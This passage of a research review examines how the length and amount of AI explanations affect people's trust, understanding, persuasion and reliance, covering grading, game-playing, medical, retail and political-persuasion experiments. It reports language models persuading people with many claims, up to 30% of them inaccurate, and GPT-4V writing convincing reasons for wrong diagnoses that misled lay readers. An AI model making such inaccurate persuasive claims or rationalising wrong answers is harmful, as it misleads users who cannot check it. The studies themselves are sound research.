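| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and how the algorithm works | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, how the algorithm works, and peers' individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Across all students, the amount of information had no detectable effect on trust (p = .42). Among students with disappointing grades, trust was highest at the middle level of information. Kizilcec concluded that the right amount of openness is "not too little and not too much".

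The curve is based on only about half of the students, probably 15 to 20 at each level. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the fall from 3.72 to 2.77 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise from 3.02 to 3.72 could be. Kizilcec tested the difference in trust between disappointed students and the others at each level. It was 1.16 points when students saw only the grade, and it disappeared at the middle level. But about 40% of that change came from lower trust among students who had received roughly the grade they expected. Their trust was lowest at the middle level, the opposite of an inverted U, although these differences may be due to chance.

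The levels also differed in the kind of information they gave. At the middle level, students read about a procedure meant to make grades fairer. At the highest level, disappointed students also saw the individual grades, which could include a harsh one. Kizilcec suggests seeing these grades may have turned their attention back to the bad result, which would lower trust even if the page was easy to read. A harsh grade could also directly lower their score on the question about trusting peers.

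The experiment measured students' trust in a grade they could not reject, so it provides no evidence about whether people follow recommendations. Kizilcec called it initial evidence for a bell-shaped curve and listed the small sample and reliance on questionnaires as limitations.

### More displays of how a program plays a game

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether more information helped people predict what a program would do. The program had learned a simple war game by playing it 30,000 times, and at each turn it had to attack one of four objects. The 124 participants came from Oregon State University, and none was studying computer science or had taken a course on AI.

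One group saw only the game and the score. A second also saw heat maps of the features that affected the program's evaluation of its moves. A third saw bars showing how many points the program expected from each move, divided into types such as damage to enemy forts. The fourth saw both. At each of 14 turns, participants predicted the program's target, then saw its choice and their group's displays. At the end, they described how the program made decisions.

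People who saw both displays described the program significantly better than people who saw neither (p = .005), and neither display alone produced a significant improvement. But on three of the 14 turns, people with both displays made the worst predictions and people with neither made the best. On one of these turns, the program attacked the enemy object with the lowest health. Some participants without displays used a simple rule to guess this, while some with both displays tried to combine everything they had seen and chose another target.

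The timing suggests that having both displays was a burden. On every turn, showing both added more time than the heat maps and the bars added separately, even when those two increases are summed. People with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

The evidence that the displays made predictions worse is weaker. If the displays had no effect on predictions, the group with both displays would still have a one-in-12 chance at each turn of coming last while the group with neither came first. If the turns were independent, this would happen at three or more of 14 turns about 10% of the time. A simple rule can also give the right prediction by luck. At two other turns, where the program attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did worse than random guessing.

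These participants were predicting a program's moves, not deciding whether to follow its advice, but the experiment still shows why a single measure of understanding can mislead. A designer would add both displays after asking people to describe the program, but remove them after looking only at those three turns.

### Longer explanations and the feeling of understanding

In *Why should I trust you?*, Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues (2024) predicted that longer explanations would make people feel they understood a recommendation less well. They created websites for invented companies and asked visitors for personal details, which an AI supposedly analysed. In one experiment, 249 people received a health and nutrition plan with an explanation of either 55 or 120 words. The short version listed the factors behind the recommendation, and the long version also explained how the calculation worked.

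People who read the longer explanation felt they understood the system better and felt more assured about it. The effect on perceived understanding was small and only just statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.50 standard deviations). These readers did not report feeling more tired, although they had twice as much to read.

Nizette and colleagues then tested a larger contrast, recommending car insurance to 235 people with explanations of either 53 or 398 words. The explanation appeared automatically for half of the participants, and the others had to press a button to see it. The table shows how well participants felt they understood the system, on average.

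| How the explanation appeared | 53 words | 398 words |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 3.62 | 3.88 |
| On request | 3.64 | 3.59 |

Again the longer explanation did better, but only when it appeared automatically. Nizette and colleagues had predicted that letting people control the display would make them feel they understood more. They suggest that managing the information themselves added to people's mental load. A simpler possibility is that some people never pressed the button, so the length of the explanation could not affect them. Three of the four averages are almost equal, so the benefit of detail comes from one group of about 60 people.

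The paper advises companies to offer more detail or more control, but not both. People's ratings of their own understanding are a weak basis for this advice, because people can feel they understand a system when they don't. Nizette and colleagues also measured trust and whether people intended to buy the service, but the recommendations came from a mock-up and were neither right nor wrong. So the experiments can't show whether the longer text would have helped anyone notice a bad insurance policy.

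In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in an AI with its accuracy, using questions that had correct answers. The answers came from three now-old language models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions on which the models' certainty varied widely, and the models answered about 55%, 50% and 63% of them correctly, respectively. In the part of the study that varied length, 179 people read the models' answers and estimated the probability that each was right.

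The model's responses came in three lengths. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a stated level of certainty. The middle version, at 24 to 34 words, added a brief reason, and the longest, at 64 to 115 words, gave a fuller one. At each length, the researchers had the model write that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, whatever its actual certainty.

People became more confident in the answer each time the explanation got longer, but they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The result was 54% for the longest explanations and 57% for the nine-word versions, and a statistical test gave moderate evidence that length made no difference.

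Both figures are low partly because the statements of certainty were unrelated to whether the answer was right. In another part of the study, people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, so they contained information about likely mistakes that readers did not get from the text.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system that states its certainty accurately by keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In these cases, people told right answers from wrong ones better than they had with ordinary explanations. A few accurate words about certainty therefore helped them do this, while about 100 words of reasons had not.

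But recognizing a doubtful answer did not help people find a better one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and 82% of these matched the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of the same cases. Matching the wording to the model's certainty did not make their final answers more accurate. The questions were hard and most participants had no specialist knowledge, so they had little to check a longer explanation against. A specialist might have found the mistakes in it.

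### More factual claims in a conversation

A chatbot can provide much more information than a fixed explanation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied this with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. They rated their agreement with a policy statement on a 100-point scale, and the model tried to increase that agreement. The study therefore measured change of opinion, not compliance with a recommendation.

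The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions on how to persuade. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Simply telling them to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points. Storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values worked less well. Across the instructions, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

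The extra claims themselves may not cause the increase of 0.3 points per claim. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but the models decided how many claims to make, and an instruction to use evidence may also change the quality of the arguments. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, with an uncertainty interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

When the models made more claims, the claims also tended to be less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share of accurate claims fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the combinations of model, training and instruction that persuaded people most, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate.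 Across all combinations, the models made an average of about six claims per conversation, and an average of 16% were inaccurate.

The false claims were probably a by-product. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims were also generally no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. People seem to have responded to the amount of apparent evidence, whether or not it was true.

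A later experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, also on British political issues, directly changed how much information the AI gave. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message, replied in less than a second and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to the length and speed of elite human debaters, with about 55 words per message and a delay of 92 seconds, it made about 12 claims and moved opinions by 4.2 points less. It also lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it.

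This is stronger evidence that quantity matters, because the researchers assigned the restriction at random. But the restriction also changed speed and length, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of claims. People rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, and these ratings fell about twice as much as ratings of how enjoyable it was. In a separate analysis, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

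Persuasion kept rising across the range as the number of claims grew, but more and more slowly. The paper relates persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds about the same amount. If the drop from 37 claims to 12 caused the whole loss of 4.2 points, each doubling would add about 2.6 points. The 13th claim would then add about 0.3 points and the 37th about 0.1.

The number of claims could persuade people as a cue, as Petty and Cacioppo's two-route account allows. Three findings bear on this:

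- People could barely tell when the AI's claims were false. The share of false claims had almost no relation to their sense that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).
- The AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4). This resembles the 1985 experiment by Wood and colleagues, in which longer arguments mainly moved students with little knowledge.
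- The effect did not fade especially fast, as the two-route account predicts for opinions formed without much thought. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 points, but the effect of human persuaders had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4.

The paper leaves open whether each claim persuades a little by itself, whether more claims make it more likely that one suits the listener, or whether people take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

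### Shoppers who see more and fewer details

Purchases show compliance more directly than opinions do, because a shopper who buys a recommended product has acted on the recommendation. In *Too Many or Too Few?* (2025; *Journal of Marketing*, January 2026), SunAh Kim, Xing Fang and Pradeep Chintagunta tested how much information shoppers should see. They worked with an American online retailer whose recommendations led to lower sales than the industry average.

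UNSW Business School's *Finding the sweet spot for online product recommendation sales* describes an experiment that ran from October to December 2019 with 47,996 customers. Some customers saw only the names of recommended products. Others also saw the price, the review rating or both. Sales were higher when customers saw either the price or the rating than when they saw both or neither.

This is an inverted U in real behaviour, in a sample hundreds of times the size of Kizilcec's. The researchers explain it by how customers browsed, not by overload. Customers who saw both details could quickly tell which products did not suit them, so they dismissed those products and looked no further. Customers who saw only names clicked on more products and stayed longer, but often gave up. Customers who saw one detail were interested enough to continue. They also used the site's search box and categories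 more, so some of the additional sales may have come from products the system had not recommended.

If this explanation is right, sales fell at the highest level of information partly because customers were better informed. The experiment is also poor evidence for a limit on working memory, since people can easily hold a price and a rating in mind. The best amount of information may also depend on how good the recommendations are. This retailer's algorithm performed poorly, and with better recommendations, showing both details might have led fewer customers to dismiss them.

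Another field experiment, *The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems*, varied the number of recommended products shown to 1.6 million shoppers. As the number increased, the chance that a shopper bought any of them first rose and then fell. Up to 64% of the fall occurred because fewer shoppers clicked on any product, which suggests that people may respond to a crowded screen by not exploring any of the options. The experiment does not show how long an explanation should be, because it varied the number of options and not the information about each one.

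Most of the other experiments could not detect this response because they paid participants to stay. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly caution that their participants talked politics with an AI for nine minutes on average, but people outside a survey might not continue a conversation full of facts for that long. More information could therefore persuade those who read it but still persuade fewer people overall.

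The results on people's intention to use AI are harder to interpret. *Balancing AI transparency* (2025) reports a web experiment in which 491 people interacted with an AI twice. Intention to use AI varied non-linearly with the system's transparency, which the paper says challenges the assumption that more transparency always increases adoption. But a non-linear relationship could also mean that intention rose and then leveled off, as persuasion did with the number of claims.

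### Testing the inverted U

The table compares the experiments and also includes *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the used-car experiment with advice from GPT-5.1. Its participants saw the overall recommendation alone, with separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations, or with both the verdicts and the explanations.

| Experiment | What varied | Amounts compared | Outcome | Result with more information |
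|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilcec | Openness about grading | 3 | Trust | Rose, then fell, among disappointed students only |
| Anderson and colleagues | Number of displays | 3 (none, one, two) | Understanding, tested by description and prediction | Better descriptions; worst predictions with two displays at 3 of 14 turns |
| Nizette and colleagues | Words | 2 | Felt understanding, trust, intention to buy | Felt understanding rose if the text appeared automatically |
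| Steyvers and colleagues | Words | 3 | Confidence in the AI, ability to tell right answers from wrong | Confidence rose; ability did not change |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Factual claims | Many | Political opinions | Persuasion rose |
| *Too Many or Too Few?* | Price and rating | 3 (none, one, two) | Purchases | Rose, then fell |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Separate verdicts and explanations | 3 (none, one, both) | Compliance and accuracy | Both rose |

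An experiment that tests just two amounts of information can't reveal a peak, because it only shows whether one amount did better than the other. Suppose people decide best with a 150-word explanation. An experimenter who compares 50 words with 150 will find that more is better, while one who compares 150 with 400 will find that less is better. An experimenter who compares 50 with 300 may find no difference and conclude that length doesn't matter. In Nizette and colleagues' insurance experiment, felt understanding was higher with 398 words than with 53 when the text appeared automatically. It could still have peaked at 200 words, or kept rising past 398.

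Their two experiments can't be combined into one longer curve either, because the health plan and the insurance policy came with different texts and different people read them. A larger effect for the insurance text might reflect the extra words, the subject or the participants.

An experiment must test at least three amounts of information to detect a peak, and three are barely enough. If the amount had no effect, the middle group would still have the highest average one time in three. To establish an inverted U, researchers must show that the outcome rises from the lowest amount to the middle one and falls from the middle to the highest. Evidence of a downward bend is not enough, because a curve that rises and then levels off also bends downwards. Even with a clear rise and fall, three amounts don't show exactly where the peak is. If 30 words do better than both 10 and 100, the best length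 could be 20 words or 70.

It is also hard to add information without changing its kind. Kizilcec's highest level added other students' grades, and the second display in Anderson and colleagues' experiment answered a different question from the first. So a fall at the highest level may come from the specific item the researchers added rather than from the amount of information. This is less of a problem in the retail experiment, because price and rating worked about equally well alone and sales fell only when customers saw both.

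The two experiments that measured compliance with recommendations in a decision task found opposite effects of giving users more information. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants made the right choice about the AI's advice in 61.8% of cases when they saw it alone, 63.1% with the separate verdicts, 63.9% with explanations and 66.9% with both. They improved by following the AI more often. In Altintas and colleagues' simulated bread shop, compliance was lowest among people who got the fullest explanation, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence. Neither experiment found that compliance rose and then fell as information increased, a pattern that overload would explain.

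The inverted U is therefore possible but unproven as a general rule. Confidence and persuasion mostly rose with more information over the ranges researchers tested, even at lengths that might seem tiring. Where outcomes fell, there was usually a plausible cause other than overload, such as a harsh grade or a quick and sensible rejection. The clearest signs of overload are the long times and missed deadlines in Anderson and colleagues' experiment.

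The account also predicts that the peak comes earlier for novices than for experts, but none of these experiments tested this directly. To test it, researchers would have to compare at least four or five lengths of the same kind of explanation, with novices and experts working on the same cases. They would also have to include wrong recommendations, because people's confidence can keep rising as explanations get longer, even after the added length has stopped helping them decide.

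### The best amount depends on the goal

If compliance and accuracy each have a peak, they may peak at different amounts of information. An extra paragraph that makes people accept more wrong recommendations raises compliance but lowers accuracy, by the formula given earlier. The invented example below shows what can happen over 100 decisions when the AI is right in 80.

| Explanation | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Total followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
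|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 10 | 66 | 10 | 66 |
| Short | 60 | 7 | 67 | 13 | 73 |
| Medium | 68 | 9 | 77 | 11 | 79 |
| Long | 70 | 14 | 84 | 6 | 76 |

In this example, the short explanation contains one fact that people can check, which helps them catch mistakes. The medium one makes them more willing to accept good advice but also leads to a few more errors. The long one sounds so thorough that people stop checking. A company would choose the long explanation if it wanted its recommendations followed, the medium one if it wanted the most correct decisions, and the short one if it wanted users to catch as many of the AI's errors as possible.

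The numbers are invented, but the experiments give reasons to expect such conflicts. Steyvers and colleagues found that users' confidence rose with the length of explanations, while their ability to recognize errors did not change. If people act on their confidence, longer explanations will make them follow both right and wrong answers more often. The conflict was reversed at the retailer, where customers who saw both price and rating could reject unsuitable products faster. The amount of information that best informed them was therefore probably larger than the amount that sold the most.

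The best amount of explanation can also depend on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the AI in the example clears payments for a bank clerk. If the clerk wrongly rejects a clearance, the bank has to make a phone call, but if the clerk accepts a wrong one, the bank loses the money. Compared with the medium explanation, the short one leads to eight more needless phone calls and two fewer lost payments. The short one is therefore better whenever a lost payment costs more than four times as much as a phone call, even though the clerk makes fewer correct decisions with it.

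## Whether users read explanations: reading time, eye tracking and reported effort

An explanation can overload people only if they read it. When a longer explanation fails to improve decisions, people may have found it too detailed, or they may have skipped it. Shortening the text could help in either case, but people who skip explanations may also need a reason to read them.

Researchers have tried to find out whether users read explanations by timing them, tracking their eyes and asking how hard they worked. All of these measures are ambiguous. A long reading time can mean that a text is long, interesting or hard to follow. An eye tracker records where people look, but they can look at a sentence without understanding it. A high effort rating means that people found a task demanding, but they may still have been able to manage it.

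### Seconds spent on an explanation

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed how 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants saw a table of facts such as grades and tuition debt, gave an answer, then saw an AI's prediction and answered again. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students (73%). One group saw the prediction without an explanation. The others also saw which facts had counted for or against the prediction, shown as a text, a bar chart or coloured highlighting in the table.

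To check their assumption that participants would read the explanations, the researchers hid an instruction in one of them, telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who took this test, 87% failed it, although they had all passed an ordinary attention check. Participants also spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

These figures understate how much people read. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where all participants had already given the right answer and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read the explanation. Someone who read the instruction to answer wrongly might have thought it was a mistake. The 44.8% probably also includes people who had no explanation to read, because the median time for the second decision across all four groups was only 5.9 seconds.

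Participants adjusted their reading, taking only about half as long over the second decision when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. The format also made a difference, as the table shows. The table's last column covers only cases in which the AI disagreed with the participant.

| Explanation | Time on second decision, compared with no explanation | Odds of switching to the AI's answer, compared with no explanation |
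|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 1.9 times | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times | 4.9 times |
| Text | 4.0 times | 6.5 times |

The added time suggests that at least some participants read the text, since skipping it would have added almost no time. It doesn't show that they found text more interesting than highlighting, because text takes longer to read.

The figures for switching are less certain. The ratio of 6.5 applies to people with no experience of AI, and its confidence interval runs from about 2 to 22. For people with experience, the model's estimates imply a ratio of only about 1.8. Participants also saw the text and the bar chart in a later round, with a different AI, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

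Overall, participants switched in 42.9% of the cases in which the AI disagreed with them (48% when it was right and 34% when it was wrong). The formats that took longest to read were also the most persuasive, but the longer reading may not have been the reason. With the format held constant, Spillner and colleagues estimated that doubling the time spent on the second decision raised the odds of switching by 13%, with a confidence interval from 3% lower to 32% higher. Switching was more clearly linked to time spent on the first decision, with people who took longer over their own answer less likely to give it up.

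Text may have persuaded some people without helping them judge the advice. Among participants with no AI experience, those who saw text switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. They could have skimmed the text and taken its length as a sign of quality, as the two-route account allows. Or they could have read every word and found no sign of the error, because a list of influential facts often doesn't reveal mistakes.

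Users spend the least time on explanations when the AI agrees with them, even though the explanation is their main chance to notice a mistake that they and the AI have both made. When the AI agreed with their answer, participants abandoned it in only 0.68% of cases.

### Looking at explanations of film recommendations

Eye tracking can show whether people looked at an explanation or at something else. *When recommendations are explainable* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which 277 people used a film recommender. Some saw why the system had recommended a particular film, some saw how it worked in general, and some saw an explanation that covered both. Each kind of explanation came as text alone or with illustrations, and a control group saw no explanation. The researchers measured attention as the total time that a person's gaze rested on the explanation.

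In *Is explanation the cure?*, a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, Wang (2026) reports that people looked at joint explanations longer than at the other two kinds. They also understood the system better with joint explanations, both by their own account and on a test. So the fuller explanation didn't put people off, at least in a laboratory where they had little else to do.

People who looked longer also tended to understand more, and the researchers concluded that part of the benefit of joint explanations came from increased attention. This conclusion is less certain because they assigned the explanations at random but not the viewing times. People who cared about how the system worked may have both looked longer and learned more. Wang also warns that very long viewing may be a sign of difficulty.

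Viewing time did not predict trust or people's attitude to the system. Text-only joint explanations modestly improved both, but illustrated ones did not. Wang suggests that poorly matched pictures add to mental load, but the gaze data give this little support, because people looked at the illustrated versions for about as long as the text-only ones. The pictures may instead have made the system seem less serious.

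### Doctors and nurse schedulers

Doctors have a stronger reason to read an explanation when a recommendation could harm a patient. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, tested whether they read explanations in such cases. In a simulated intensive care ward, 19 doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while they chose drug doses for a mannequin with sepsis. They then saw a recommended dose on a screen, with four explanations beside it. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, without a real AI, and made some of them dangerous.

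Doctors made an average of 962 gaze fixations on the AI screen when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself. But if 94 and 75 are averages for each of the four explanations, the explanations together account for about 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or 29%.

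The doctors looked at each of the four explanations between 3.3 and 6.1 times as much as they would have if their gaze had wandered at random. Relative to chance, they looked most at the one that listed similar cases from the AI's training data, which they also rated least useful (1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4). They may have looked at it for so long because they couldn't work out what to do with it. None of the four explanations had ratings that matched how much doctors looked at it.

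People tend to blink less when they concentrate, so blink rate is a rough measure of concentration. The doctors blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI material and 12 times while looking at the patient, the monitor and the chart. This suggests they concentrated less on the AI material, which is hard to reconcile with overload. However, they always saw it after examining the patient, when the hardest part of the work may have been over.

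Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, also report from the same simulation that doctors did not look back at the chart or the monitor more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The doctors still rejected most of the unsafe advice. Skipping the explanation may have been reasonable, because an experienced doctor can recognize a dangerous dose without reading why a program suggested it.

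An explanation can also direct people back to the evidence. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), 56 medical students and doctors looked for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays, with advice that the researchers had arranged to be right in 75% of cases. Half of the participants could open a card showing which part of the image to check and what to look for.

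When the advice was wrong, people who had the card available moved their gaze between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 times for those without it. Han and colleagues point out that this switching can reflect uncertainty as well as checking. People with the card also looked at the X-ray for longer, 5.1 seconds compared with 4.3. But in 31% of the cases with wrong advice, they accepted the advice without opening the card or zooming in on the image.

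Other explanations seem to draw attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested advice on shift plans with and without explanations. With explanations, participants spent a median of 23.7% of their viewing time on the advice area, compared with 18.8% without them, and looked less intensely at the plan itself. Some of this change was inevitable because the advice area contained more to read. The paper suggests that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye, but the gaze data would look the same if participants had skipped checks they should have made. Fact-checkers in Warren and colleagues' study also opened fewer documents when they had an explanation.

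### How much effort clinicians report

If explanations overwhelm people, ratings of mental demand should rise as the detail increases. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* tested this on 28 clinicians who diagnosed breast ultrasound images with an AI that was right in 81% of cases. They worked first without the AI and then with four levels of support, with ten images at each. After each level they rated mental demand and stress on five-point scales. The table compares their ratings with those for the recommendation alone.

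| What clinicians saw | Mental demand | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and probability of each diagnosis | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| The same, with the suspected tumour marked | −0.18 | +0.39 |
| The same, with areas of high and low confidence marked | −0.11 | +0.21 |

The only statistically significant change was the rise in stress when the AI marked the tumour (p = .015). The researchers write that the most detailed level increased mental demand, but the ratings don't support this. Mental demand at that level was slightly lower than with the recommendation alone, and the small rise from the previous level could easily be due to chance.

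The rise in stress is weak evidence of overload. It shrank when clinicians got still more detail. With six comparisons, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about 9% of the time if the comparisons were independent. All the clinicians went through the levels in the same order, so practice could have made the later levels feel easier and hidden a real increase in load, or tiredness could have made them more stressful. With 28 people, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

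Clinicians took longer to make a diagnosis when the AI gave a confidence below 90% than when it gave none. They may have treated low confidence as a reason to look more carefully, but the AI was probably also less confident about the more difficult images.

### Overwhelmed or not reading

Some claims that explanations overload users are made without measuring overload directly. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) suggests that an earlier experiment found less benefit from explanations partly because dermatologists saw too many of them, including ones in which the AI had little confidence. But the earlier experiment also gave participants more tasks and used a slightly less accurate AI, and either difference could explain the result.

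Evidence that people overlook explanations is more direct but also thin. *f-RecX* (Al-Hazwani, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2025) asked 19 people to find the explanations in familiar recommendation services. Participants correctly identified 66% of the explanations, and only one person (5%) fully recognized the one on Netflix. The project's summary describes a third of explanations as unread, but people may read a line of text without recognizing it as an explanation. In a separate online study, the most popular length was about 20 words, and nobody preferred a full paragraph.

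Interviews can reveal reasons that reading times and gaze data miss. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care, where people work under time pressure and differ in how well they know the language. Staff could easily leave long text unread, and some who read it might find it too hard. A study of six people can't establish how often either happens.

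On balance, the evidence better supports selective reading. People spent less time on explanations when the AI agreed with them, and the clinicians did not report higher mental demand when given more detail. Paid participants who know they are being timed or eye-tracked probably also read more than they would at work. But participants in Spillner and colleagues' experiment did not skip the text explanations entirely, since text took the most time and changed the most minds. Long explanations may fail there because people read enough to be persuaded but not enough to find a mistake.

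Explanations may still overload some readers. In another of Wang's experiments, people who knew little about AI generally gained no understanding from an explanation of news recommendations. That experiment did not include eye tracking, so they may have read the explanation without understanding it, or they may not have read it.

None of these studies varied the length of one kind of explanation while tracking people's gaze. An experiment that did so could place a visible error at the start of some explanations and near the end of others. People who miss the late error without ever looking at it are skipping text. If people look at the error but miss it more often in long explanations than in short ones, the length is probably overwhelming them.

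## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far had no special training in the task. Professionals can compare an explanation with what they already know, so according to the two-route account they should accept good reasons and reject bad ones. Whether they do seems to depend on how much they know about the particular case, which their job title doesn't reliably indicate.

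### Lay people and doctors diagnosing skin images

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of support on 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors. Everyone saw an AI's diagnosis and its stated confidence. One group saw only that, while the others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's diagnosis, and the other half saw it from the start. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same main figures for the published version.

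After a short lesson on the warning signs, the lay people judged whether each of 12 moles was a melanoma or harmless. The AI was an image classifier that was right about 10 of the 12 moles for every participant. A separate model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, which can process images, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it the classifier's diagnosis and told it to give the reasons for that diagnosis, whether or not the diagnosis was right.

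The table shows how many percentage points lay people's accuracy changed after they saw the AI's diagnosis.

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations produced the largest gain and the largest loss. The loss was significantly larger than with the diagnosis alone (p = .035), but overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the four kinds of support.

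If all errors count equally, the written explanations seem worthwhile with an AI this accurate. Compared with the diagnosis alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong, so they would reduce overall accuracy only if the AI was right in less than about 58% of cases. At the AI's actual accuracy, the explanations would do more harm than good if the errors they caused were more than about 3.7 times as harmful as the errors they prevented. AI help mostly improved recognition of harmless moles. Accuracy on these rose by about 11 points across all kinds of support, which implies a rise of only about one point for melanomas.

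Lay people also followed poor explanations. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, accuracy was about 9 to 12 points higher with written explanations than with similar images or heat maps. People seem to have responded to something other than the content, as the two-route account predicts for readers with little knowledge.

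The explanations rarely mentioned features that weren't there. In one case, the classifier misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation mentioned that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, so a reader who had just learned the rules could check the claim, find some support for it and still reach the wrong answer.

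### How far the doctors resisted errors

The doctors had the harder task of typing their three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 images of conditions such as atopic dermatitis and Lyme disease. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. Without the AI, the doctors put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases, and its help raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

Explanations did not add to this gain. Accuracy rose by about 26 points among doctors who saw only the diagnosis and its confidence, and by about 18 points among those who also saw a written explanation. The difference could be due to chance (p = .268), so the study doesn't establish that explanations reduced the gain.

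When the AI was wrong, doctors' accuracy hardly changed, whatever kind of support they had. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's interpretation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while non-experts use the explanation to form an opinion.

This interpretation may be right, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it because the doctors' accuracy without help was already low. A doctor who would have been wrong alone is still wrong after accepting the AI's wrong diagnosis, so accepting it doesn't lower measured accuracy. Lay people were right about 70% of the time without help, so their accuracy could fall much further. A better measure of resistance would be how often doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one.

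The two groups also did different tasks, so Xu and colleagues gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The students were more likely than the doctors to be "deferential", meaning that they gave right answers only when the AI was right. The difference was about 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). Participants with less expertise in skin disease were also more likely to be deferential.

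The students' results are better evidence that expertise matters, because the task was the same. But whether someone counts as deferential also depends on their skill. If the AI is wrong about two images, a doctor who ignores it and has an 11.5% chance of being right about each one will still miss both 78% of the time and count as deferential. A less skilled student who ignored the AI would count as deferential even more often. This may also partly explain why deferential lay people had been less accurate than others before they saw the AI's diagnosis (65.8% compared with 72.5%).

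Written explanations did seem to help doctors judge when they were likely to be right. The correlation between doctors' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could be useful even if explanations don't make the first diagnosis more accurate, because doctors who know when they are likely to be wrong can ask for a biopsy or refer the patient to a specialist.

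### Answering before or after the AI

Participants who saw the AI's diagnosis from the start later reconsidered their answers with the diagnosis hidden. Among both lay people and doctors, their final accuracy was about the same as that of participants who had answered alone first.

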